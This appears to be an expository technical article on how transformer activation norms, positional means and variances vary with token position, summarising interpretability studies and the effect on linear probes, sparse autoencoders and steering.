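# How the norm, mean and variance of transformer activations change with token position

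## The residual stream and the statistics that can depend on position

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. For each token, or piece of the text, it computes an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Researchers use these vectors to work out what a model represents, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. But the vectors also vary with the token's position in the text, which has little to do with meaning. Their typical length (norm), their average over many texts and their spread around that average can all differ between the 10th token and the 10,000th. A detector that uses these vectors and was tuned on short texts may therefore give misleading scores on long ones.

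### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A transformer reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A token's *position* is its place in the sequence, counted from the first token. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately.

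Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth a token's vector is the embedding plus everything the layers below have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. They point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, for example by adding the opposite vector. Anything position-dependent that an early layer adds therefore also reaches the layers above, unless a layer in between deletes it.

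An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of one head for the token at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that the head receives for token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The weights $a_{tj}$ are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of transformed vectors. To get the weights, the head computes a *query* vector for token $t$ and a *key* vector for each token $j$, takes their dot products as scores, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The condition $j \le t$ is the *causal mask*: a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The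 first token therefore averages over nothing but itself, while the thousandth can draw on a thousand vectors.

Almost all current models normalize the vector before each part of a layer, an arrangement known as *pre-norm*. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update of the stream $h$ in layer $l$ as

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l)).$$

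Norm stands for LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size; LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. The attention part and the MLP receive only this rescaled copy. The stream itself accumulates additions without being rescaled, a fact that *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) uses in its proofs. The architecture therefore does not keep the stream at a fixed size across layers or positions.

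### How a transformer gets information about position

Attention without a mask or a position mechanism does not use token order. In *Position Encoding in Transformers*, Li (2026) writes this as $\text{Attention}(PX) = P\,\text{Attention}(X)$ for any reordering $P$ of the input vectors $X$, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. The causal mask breaks this symmetry by separating earlier tokens from later ones, but it gives no precise measure of the distance between them, and most designers supply one explicitly.

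- *Learned position embeddings*, as in GPT-2 and GPT-3, are a table with one vector per position, and the model adds the vector for position $t$ to the token's embedding. The table has a fixed number of rows, so the model has no vector at all for positions past the end.
- *Sinusoidal embeddings*, from the original transformer of 2017, work the same way but take the vector from fixed sine and cosine functions.
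- *ALiBi*, from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, lowers the attention score between two tokens by a penalty proportional to the distance between them.
- *RoPE* (rotary position embedding) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. In the dot product the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance.
- *NoPE* is the name for having no explicit position encoding.

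Of these, only learned and sinusoidal embeddings add a vector to the residual stream. ALiBi and RoPE change the attention weights, not the vectors that attention averages. This matters because RoPE is now the default, as *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) notes. Some newer hybrid models alternate attention over the whole text with local layers that take less compute. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole-text layers in hybrid models have moved from RoPE to partial RoPE and most recently to no position encoding (NoPE), as in the 2026 model Kimi K3.

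The stream in such models still carries information about position. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE model on sequences of 1,024 tokens. They then trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from its activation vector at each layer. At the first layer the classifiers did no better than chance. Within four layers they could estimate position, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as on a model with learned position embeddings. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a NoPE model can represent both absolute and relative position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of absolute position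 in the attention patterns of RoPE models. Part of this comes through the residual stream, even though RoPE itself never modifies the stream.

A classifier that recovers position shows that the vector contains positional information, but one has to measure the vectors themselves to find the direction of the effect and its size relative to everything else in the vector.

### Norm, positional mean and variance

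Running many texts through a model gives, at a fixed layer, one activation vector $x_t$ per text at each position $t$. The *norm* $\|x_t\|$ is the Euclidean length of a single vector. The *positional mean* $\mu_t = \mathbb{E}\,x_t$ is the average vector over texts. The *total variance* $V_t = \mathbb{E}\,\|x_t - \mu_t\|^2$ is the average squared distance from that mean, which equals the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

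One identity ties the three together:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_t\|^2 = \|\mu_t\|^2 + V_t .$$

This follows from writing each vector as the mean plus a remainder, $x_t = \mu_t + r_t$. Its squared length is $\|\mu_t\|^2 + 2\,\mu_t \cdot r_t + \|r_t\|^2$. The remainders average to zero over texts, so the middle term does too, and the last term averages to $V_t$.

Suppose the positional mean at position 100 has norm 6 and the total variance there is 64. The average squared norm is then 36 + 64 = 100, so the root-mean-square norm is 10. If the mean has norm 8 at position 10,000 and the variance is 36, the root-mean-square norm is still 10. A plot of norm against position would be flat, but the mean, which all texts share, would account for 64% of the average squared norm instead of 36%. The dot product of two unrelated texts' activations at the same position averages $\|\mu_t\|^2$. If every individual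 norm is close to 10, their average cosine similarity therefore rises from about 0.36 to about 0.64, even though the texts themselves are no more alike.

The positional mean can also change direction without changing length. For example, suppose a two-dimensional mean is (6, 0) at half of the positions and (0, 6) at the other half. Its norm is 6 everywhere, but its average over all positions is (3, 3). Subtracting this average from the mean at each position gives the *positional offset*, which here is (3, −3) or (−3, 3). When most of the variation in the offsets lies along a few directions, those directions span a *positional subspace*.

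Pooling positions hides these differences. The variance of a pooled sample is the average variance within positions plus the average squared norm of the offsets. In the two-dimensional example, if the variance at each position is 64, the pooled variance is 64 + 18 = 82, and you can't tell from the total how much comes from position. Differences between positions also add to the pooled spread of norms. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), the coefficient of variation of the norm (its standard deviation divided by its average) was much larger over all prompt tokens together than over generated tokens, because prompt positions, especially the first, have different typical norms.

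Papers can differ in what they mean by norm and variance, which matters when comparing their results. Many report the average norm, which is never larger than the root-mean-square norm. For example, if half the vectors have norm 2 and half have norm 14, the average is 8 and the root mean square is 10. "Variance" may mean the spread over texts at one position, or the spread of one vector's coordinates around their own average, which is what LayerNorm uses. The choice of texts also matters. Documents tend to open with titles and greetings, and only long documents reach position 10,000, so simply averaging at each position mixes the effect of position with that of content. Taking passages of equal length from random places in long documents removes most of this problem.

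### Change across layers is a different thing

Norms also change with depth, and that effect is larger and better known. In 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grew roughly exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The pattern was common among the models compared, but in some the norm fell over part of the depth.

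The norm also grows with depth in more recent models. Csordás and colleagues observed this in Llama 3.1 70B, and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that the average norm rose over five sampled layers by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in a Llama model. The pre-norm design makes some growth likely because layers keep adding vectors to a sum that nothing rescales. If the additions were all the same size and at right angles to the stream, the norm would grow only as the square root of their number. Exponential growth requires the additions to grow with the stream, as they did in GPT-2 XL.

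Growth with depth does not show whether the norm changes with position. Growth with depth is measured across layers at the same token, while positional change is measured across positions at the same layer. Suppose that the typical norm at layer 20 is 50 at both position 100 and position 10,000, and that it doubles at both positions by layer 36. The norm then changes with depth but not with position. It could equally change with position but not with depth, so positional change has to be measured at a fixed layer.

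### Concept directions and the scores that people read from them

Many methods for interpreting or monitoring a model rely on a *concept direction*, a direction in activation space along which activations differ depending on whether a concept is present. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average activation over texts without the concept from the average over texts with it. Another is to fit a classifier. For example, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a logistic regression to activations of Google's Gemma 3 models to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions.

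Given such a direction $w$, a *linear probe* scores an activation $x$ as $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant, and classifies the concept as present when the score passes a threshold. A *cosine readout* uses the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$, $w \cdot x / (\|w\|\,\|x\|)$, which lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the activation's length.

Both depend on the texts used for fitting. Let $w$ have norm one, and suppose that on short texts the dot product $w \cdot x$ averages 0 without the concept and 4 with it, so 2 is a sensible threshold. If the positional offset at some late position adds 1.5 along $w$, the averages there become 1.5 and 5.5. The two groups are as far apart as before, but text without the concept now averages just under the threshold, and much of it will score above 2. Higher variance can also cause errors, even if the averages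 stay the same, because the two groups' scores overlap more. A cosine readout divides by the norm of $x$, so it also responds to changes in that norm that are unrelated to $w$. All of this can happen within the *trained context length*, the longest sequence on which the model was trained, and the fitted statistics are even less likely to hold beyond it.

Readouts sometimes fail badly on long inputs, but position is only one possible reason. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The main cause seems to be that a harmful request occupies a small part of a very long prompt, so averaging dilutes its scores. When they instead took the maximum of a moving average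 of the scores, the linear probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, so the signal was still present in individual tokens' scores. False alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%, as one would expect from taking a maximum over so many tokens, even without positional drift.

Content can also change a readout. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, factual answers about the topic under discussion came to score as less factual than false ones, while answers to generic questions kept roughly their original order. A positional offset cannot explain that reversal, because the researchers compared "Yes" with "No" at the same position after the same question, and an offset common to both cancels in the subtraction. The offset does not cancel when a readout scores single texts against a fixed threshold. Such a readout needs a *padding control*, which places irrelevant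 text of matched length before the input to separate the effect of added context from that of its content.

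## How the norm changes along a sequence

In most models, the average norm at a fixed layer spikes sharply at the first token. Many papers describe this spike, but there is much less evidence on how the norm behaves after it, especially beyond the first thousand tokens.

### The first token

Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) before every text. Ruscio and colleagues tracked its norm in Llama-3.2-3B over eight prompts. The norm was 1.13 in the embedding, about 20 after the first layer and 594 by layer 5, and it stayed there through at least layer 20. In Mistral-7B, the BOS norm peaked at 265. Both 594 and 265 are about 14 times the typical norm of later tokens at the same layer. The BOS norm was the same for every prompt because the causal mask lets BOS attend only to itself.

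Other models show the same pattern with different ratios. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) gives a ratio of 11 for Gemma 3 12B at layer 7. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 small is more than ten times that of other positions, except in the early layers and the final one. Measurements in those layers can therefore miss the spike.

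Removing BOS from the input usually moves the norm spike to the ordinary word that now comes first. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed LLaMA-7B every token in its vocabulary as the first and only token. The vast majority had very large norms in the middle layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that models single out the first position within two layers even without BOS.

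A transformer can also work without the spike. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. The first token's norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 with LayerNorm, but stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer without it.

### What one large norm does to an average

Suppose the first token has norm 14 and every later token has norm 1. Over 100 tokens the average norm is only 1.13, but the first token accounts for 196 of the total squared norm of 295, or 66%. Methods that work with squared lengths, such as principal component analysis (PCA), will mostly describe that one token. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Ning and colleagues often left the first token out of their PCA plots for this reason.

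In this example, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the norm, a measure of its relative spread, is 114%, although 99 of the 100 tokens have the same norm. Over a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the CV falls to 41%. Two samples of text can therefore have very different CVs just because one has longer sequences.

The first token also distorts fitted trends. A straight line fitted to norm against position over the 100 tokens falls from 1.51 to 0.75, so the norm appears to halve even though it is flat after the first token. Over 1,000 tokens, the fitted line still falls by about 8% of the typical norm, which could be mistaken for a real but modest drift.

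The first token's norm can change the conclusion of a study. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* measures how much of its depth a model uses and compares the result with a reference value. In the default measurement, which pools all tokens, Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference, by 17%. After any of several corrections for the first token's norm, it was below the reference like the other models, by 27% to 42%. Scaling every token's vector to the same length was enough to produce this change.

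The case for excluding the first token is strongest when that token is BOS, because its vector is the same for every text and dropping it loses no information about the text. When the first token is an ordinary word, dropping it loses a little information, but its norm still depends more on the word's position than on its meaning. Anyone who needs to keep the token can instead scale each vector to unit length, though this also removes any other change in the norm they might want to measure.

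### Prompts and generated text

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, by Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva, has the broadest comparison across current model families. The paper studies steering, which means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations as it generates text. Some steering methods keep each activation's norm fixed, so Aparin and Gaintseva first measured how much norms vary naturally. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten collections of text, including web pages, questions, stories, scientific papers and code.

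The table gives the CV of the norm three quarters of the way up each model, averaged over the ten collections. "Last prompt token" uses one token from each prompt, "all prompt tokens" pools every position in the prompts, and "generated tokens" covers the model's replies.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
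| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The middle column is so much larger because it pools positions. The paper's appendix plots the average norm and its CV at each position. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first prompt token is an outlier, and the CV levels off after the first few tokens. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled positions cumulatively from the start of the prompt, the early tokens dominated the CV at first and mattered less as more text was included, as in the arithmetic above.

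That arithmetic also suggests how large the first token's norm must be in Qwen2.5-7B. If all other tokens had the same norm, the first token's norm would need to be at least about 94 times theirs to produce a CV of 479%, whatever the prompt length. The true ratio may differ because the other tokens' norms also vary, but a ratio of 14 would be far too small.

For generated tokens, the average norm at a fixed layer is nearly constant across positions in most of the instruction-tuned models. The norm varies more across prompt tokens, but most of that variation comes from the first token, which a reply never contains. The table's prompt column includes the first few tokens. The plateau in the position-by-position curves suggests that leaving them out would greatly shrink the gap between prompts and replies.

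The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, with a CV of 89.6% for generated tokens compared with 12.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Aparin and Gaintseva note that the base model is less stable when it generates freely, especially in later layers, but they do not trace the cause.

Gemma is the other exception, because its norms vary widely even among last prompt tokens. Their CV ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, compared with 5% to 13% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The CV is also high at individual prompt positions in many of Gemma's layers, so position can't be the main source of the variation. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to where Gemma normalizes. A diagram in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) shows that Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm to the output of each attention and MLP part as well as to its input. This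 explanation is plausible, but Aparin and Gaintseva did not test it, and with one Gemma model among the seven they could not separate the effect of normalization from that of the family's other features.

### Whether the norm contains the concept

Variation in the norm would matter more if the norm itself indicated whether a concept was present. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether it does by training three linear probes for each model and dataset, one on the raw activation, one on the activation scaled to unit length, and one on the norm alone. Of the four datasets, one covered truthfulness, one covered toxicity and two covered sentiment.

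Scaling to unit length made almost no difference to accuracy. Over all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and unit-length probes never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points. For sentiment in short film reviews, for example, the raw probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 92.5% and the unit-length probe 92.4%. The probes that used only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance, even on Gemma, whose norms vary widely.

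For these concepts, a detector gains little from the norm, and a change in norm with position could shift a raw score even if the concept stays the same. The experiment did not vary position, so it does not show that a unit-length probe trained on early tokens would work on late ones. The direction of the activation can also change along a sequence, and scaling to unit length does not correct for that. The norm may still matter for steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength of an edit as a fraction of each token's norm.

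### Other reasons for a sloping curve

Even with the first token excluded, a norm curve can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with position. The clearest example is a chat model's input, which starts with a fixed series of tokens marking the beginning of the user's turn. Lieberum and colleagues left these tokens out when they trained on activations from an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, because they have much larger norms than the rest and are the same in every document. Averaging over more texts can't separate the effect of the token from the effect of its position, because every text has the same token at that position. Separating them would require placing other tokens there or moving the template.

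The type of token can matter in ordinary text too. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, a minority of LLaMA-7B's tokens did not have a very large norm even when placed first. If commas and nouns have different typical norms, the average at each position will partly depend on how common each is there. Titles contain few commas, so a curve that starts at the beginning of documents could slope for this reason alone.

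Mixing texts of different lengths can also create a slope in the average norm. Suppose half of the prompts are short questions with a typical norm of 50, and half are articles with a typical norm of 60. If every question ends before position 50, the average is 55 until about that point and 60 afterward, even though the norm does not change within either group. Pooling collections like those of Aparin and Gaintseva, which include both single questions and scientific papers, could produce this effect. Plotting a separate curve for each collection avoids some of it.

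### Reconstruction error by position

In 2024, researchers working on sparse autoencoders reported a different positional effect. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that these directions correspond to meaningful features. The reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation, indicates how well the dictionary covers the activations at a position.

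Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with texts of 64 tokens and found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct. They suggested that activations at later positions contain more features, which makes sense because later tokens have more context to draw on. The two dictionary entries that were active most often were always the same. One became more active later in the text, and the other was more active early on, excluding the first token. The third most often active entry responded most strongly to the first token. GPT-2 has learned position embeddings, so one would expect some entries of this kind.

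*Gemma Scope*, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2, extended the measurement to 1,024 tokens. Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS and other special tokens. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on where they took the activations:

- For the residual stream, the error kept rising and leveled off gradually.
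- For the outputs of attention heads, it also rose throughout, but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For the outputs of MLPs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

One speculation is that attention has more information to process when there is more context, while much of the MLPs' computation involves short runs of neighboring words. Other layers and autoencoder sizes gave similar curves.

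The two groups scaled their activations differently. Gao and colleagues scaled every vector to unit length before measuring the error, so differences in norm between positions could not directly affect it. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations from one place in the model by the same constant. If the norm grew by 10% along the sequence and the relative error stayed the same, their measured error would grow by 21%. Part of the rise in Gemma could therefore come from the norm, but that would not explain the rise in GPT-2.

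Gao and colleagues found that the first token was by far the easiest to reconstruct, even though its norm was more than ten times that of other tokens. Scaling to unit length has the same effect as dividing the squared error by the squared norm. A squared error of 0.2 is therefore a relative error of 20% at a token with norm 1, but only about 0.1% (0.2/196) at a token with norm 14. An autoencoder can reach such a low relative error at the first token by learning the one direction that the token's vector always follows, even if it misses almost everything else in the vector.

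A small relative error can also be large in absolute terms. At norm 14, a relative error of 1% is a squared error of 1.96, almost ten times the error at the ordinary token in the example. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions at layers where the first token had a large norm, the model's predictions worsened more at that token than at others. The low relative error therefore did not mean that the reconstruction was good enough for the model to use. They thought the large component mainly serves the attention of later tokens.

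Later researchers have tried to avoid the positional effect. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used 300 texts of 1,024 tokens for *Gemma Scope* and similar autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only the activations after position 200, citing Lieberum and colleagues' finding. This precaution is sensible but does not test the finding, and no one seems to have repeated the measurement on a newer model or a much longer text.

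### How far the published curves reach

The longest published norm curve appears to be the one that Ning and colleagues made for LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They ran 64 passages from old books through the model, each 2,048 tokens long, the full context length it was trained on. They also ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2. The paper calls this model GPT-2 Large but numbers its layers from 0 to 11, which would fit GPT-2 small. Both curves show the spike at the first token, and Ning and colleagues discuss only that spike. Each curve is an average over many middle layers, so a rise in some layers could cancel a fall in others.

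Aparin and Gaintseva used more recent models but do not give the prompt lengths for their curves. Their steering experiments generated 128 tokens at a time. One of their models, Llama 3.1, has a trained context length of about 128,000 tokens, so even 2,048 tokens would cover less than 2% of it.

No one seems to have published a curve of the norm over many thousands of tokens for a current open-weight model. The shorter published curves have a flat stretch, which makes a sudden change soon after the first few tokens unlikely in most Llama and Qwen models. A slow drift is harder to rule out. If the norm grew by 1% per thousand tokens, it would be about 2% larger after 2,048 tokens, well below the usual variation between texts, but more than 60% larger after 50,000.

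## The average activation at each position and its principal components

Averaging the activation vectors at each position over many texts shows how much of an activation depends on position alone. The average also retains information about direction, which a norm curve loses by reducing each vector to one number.

### Splitting an activation into four parts

Take $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, and let $x_{c,t}$ be the activation of text $c$ at position $t$ in a fixed layer. Each activation is then a sum of four parts:

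$$x_{c,t} = \mu + p_t + q_c + r_{c,t}$$

- The *global mean* $\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} x_{c,t}$ is the average over all texts and positions.
- The *positional offset* $p_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} x_{c,t} - \mu$ is the positional mean minus the global mean.
- The *context mean* $q_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} x_{c,t} - \mu$ is the amount by which text $c$ differs from other texts on average.
- The *remainder* $r_{c,t}$ is whatever is left, including most of what is specific to the token.

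The table shows one coordinate of the activations for two texts with three positions each.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Text B | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Position average | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The global mean is 5, the offsets for positions 1, 2 and 3 are −3, 1 and 2, and the context means are 1 for text A and −1 for text B. The value for text A at position 3 is 10, which is the sum of the global mean (5), the position offset (2), the context mean (1) and the remainder (2).

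The squared differences from the global mean add up to 50, of which the offsets account for 28, the context means for 6 and the remainders for 16. The parts add up exactly because the cross terms cancel, as they did in the identity for the norm. Position accounts for 56% of the variation in this example, but much of that could be chance because there are only two texts.

### Results for GPT-2, BLOOM and Llama 2

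In 2023 measurements of several models, the positional offsets had an estimated rank of about 8 to 13, where rank is the number of directions along which the offsets vary by more than noise would explain. The activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the positional subspace is small.

The size of the offsets differed much more between models. With the global mean subtracted from the activations, the ratio of offset size to activation size was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.3 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. This order fits their position encodings, since only GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream. BLOOM uses ALiBi and Llama 2 uses RoPE, so their offsets have to arise inside the layers. But the models also differ in size, training data and vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

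These figures are ratios of operator norms, not shares of variance. If a set of vectors forms the rows of a matrix, the matrix's operator norm is the square root of the largest sum of the vectors' squared projections onto any one direction. Each ratio therefore compares the size of the offsets along their main direction with the size of the activations along their own main direction.

Suppose the offsets vary along one direction with variance 4, and content varies along 100 other directions with variance 1 each. The largest variance along any direction is 4 for both the offsets and the activations, so the ratio is 1, but position accounts for only 4 of the 104 units of total variance, or about 4%. The ratio can also be lower than position's share of the variance. If the offsets vary along ten directions with variance 1 each, and content varies along one other direction with variance 4, the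 ratio is 0.5, but position accounts for 10 of the 14 units, or 71%.

The squared ratio is the variance of the offsets along their main direction divided by the variance of the activations along theirs. It is about 58% to 71% in GPT-2, 9% in BLOOM and 0.5% to 4% in Llama 2. Even a small ratio can matter for a particular concept. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 50 along their main direction and the ratio before squaring is 0.1, so the offsets have a standard deviation of 5 along theirs. If content has a standard deviation of only 2 along the offsets' main direction, position changes the activations along it more than content does.

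The first token could also distort the ratio. Its vector is nearly the same in every text, so its large norm would count almost entirely as a positional offset. Suppose later tokens have norm 1 and the first token has norm 14, which is about the relative size in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In a text of 512 tokens, the first token contributes 196 to the sum of squares and the other 511 contribute 511. Even if those 511 all lay along one direction, the ratio would be at least about √(196/707), or 0.53. The much lower figures for Llama 2 suggest that they exclude the first token.

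The cosine between the directions of the offsets and those of the context parts was about 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the overlap in Llama 2 is much larger than it would be for random directions. But activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. If position and content both act mainly along the few directions in which the model's activations vary most, they will overlap even without any closer connection. Either way, removing the positional subspace from Llama 2 would remove some content too.

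No one seems to have repeated this decomposition on a more recent model. Llama 2 was trained with a context length of 4,096 tokens, so these results can't show how the offsets behave at position 50,000 in a model built for long texts.

### Sampling error

An average over a limited number of texts differs from the true mean by chance. If the texts are independent and the total variance at a position is $V$, the error in the average over $C$ texts has an expected squared norm of $V/C$. With a total variance of 100 and 100 texts, this is 1, so an estimated offset would have a norm of about 1 even if position had no effect.

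The noise in the offset is slightly smaller if every text covers every position. Each context mean then shifts the average by the same amount at all positions, and subtracting the global mean cancels the shift. If context means make up 30 of the 100 units of variance, the noise in the offset has a norm of about 0.84.

This cancellation fails when the texts have different lengths, because the average at a late position then includes the context means of only the longest texts. Whatever those means have in common would look like an effect of position.

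Noise also makes offsets look larger than they are, because it adds to their squared norm. With noise of norm 1, a true offset of norm 1 would appear to have a norm of about 1.41, and the cosine between the estimated and true offsets would be about 0.71. To avoid this bias, one can split the texts randomly into two halves and estimate the offsets in each. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the dot product of the two estimates averages to the squared norm of the true offset, which is zero if position has no effect.

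If the total variance is 100, reducing the norm of the error in the average to 0.1 takes 10,000 texts. Measuring the offset along one chosen direction takes far fewer. If the activations have a variance of 1 along that direction, 100 texts are enough for a standard error of 0.1.

### Separating position from content

Averaging over more texts doesn't remove the effect of content if content changes systematically with position. Suppose the fifth token belongs to a title in 30% of documents and the 500th in almost none, and that the average activation on title words differs from that on ordinary prose by a vector of norm 10. The averages at positions 5 and 500 then differ by a vector of norm about 3, even in a model that ignores position.

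Cutting passages from random places removes these aligned openings, but the model still has almost no information about the topic at the third token of a passage and a great deal at the thousandth. An offset between the average activations at these positions could come from this difference in information rather than from position or the number of earlier tokens.

Random-token inputs can separate these explanations. A researcher draws each token independently, ideally at its usual frequency so that rare tokens don't fill the sequence. Every position then has the same mix of tokens, and earlier tokens carry no information about later ones. Any offset beyond sampling error comes from how the model handles position and the number of preceding tokens. Topic knowledge explains little of the offsets if passages cut at random places give roughly the same ones as random tokens. If documents aligned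 at their beginnings give different offsets, the content of the openings is the likely reason.

The test has a weakness, because random tokens are unlike anything the model saw in training. The model might produce offsets that it never produces on real text, or fail to produce its usual ones. A match between the offsets on random tokens and on real text is therefore more informative than a mismatch.

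### The helix in GPT-2's position embeddings

GPT-2's position embeddings are part of the model, so we can examine them without running texts and without sampling error. GPT-2 small has 1,024 of these vectors, each with 768 coordinates. The first three principal components account for about 90% of their variance. In these three dimensions, the vectors form a helix, with neighboring positions next to each other.

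A 2023 comparison of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL, whose helix was much weaker. The plots leave out the first position because it is an outlier. In the OpenAI models, the first hundred positions seem to use partly different directions, and leaving them out made the helix cleaner and increased the share of variance captured by three dimensions.

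A helix would be useful because many patterns in language depend on the distance between tokens. Moving ten positions along a helix requires the same rotation and shift from any starting point, so an attention head could learn one operation for "ten tokens back." A straight line would also allow this, but keeping a thousand positions well apart on a line requires some very long vectors. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the norms of GPT-2's positional vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, so the vectors change mainly in direction.

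Gibson also found that token embeddings are nearly orthogonal to position embeddings, with a maximum cosine of 0.15. The squared norm of their sum is therefore close to the sum of their squared norms. Since the position embeddings have similar norms, this total depends little on position, and LayerNorm shrinks a token's embedding by about the same factor at every position. Gibson expects that keeping the norm of positional offsets steady would also benefit models without position embeddings, but did not test this.

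The helix is still visible deeper in the network. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2's activations over texts and middle layers and plotted every pair of the first six principal components. All 15 plots showed a clear pattern along the sequence, so the curve extends into more than three dimensions.

Learned position embeddings have a similar structure in BERT and ALBERT, two older families of models that read text in both directions. *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) applied PCA to the embeddings of 12 such models. In one version of ALBERT, ten components contained almost all of the variance among the position embeddings but only 21% of the variance among the word embeddings. In BERT, the first ten components contained 53% to 65% of the positional variance.

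The leading components were smooth waves along the sequence. They came in pairs with the same frequency, like a sine and a cosine, so plotting one member of a pair against the other gives roughly a circle. In the same ALBERT model, the main frequencies included 1, 5, 15 and 49 full cycles over 512 positions. The first and last vectors lay off the circle, probably because these positions always held the same special tokens in training. The model only received the sum of the position embedding and the token's embedding, so training did not determine how to divide the sum between them.

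### Why smooth change looks like waves

PCA can find waves in data that contain none, so waves or spirals in the principal components are not enough to conclude that a model represents position with them.

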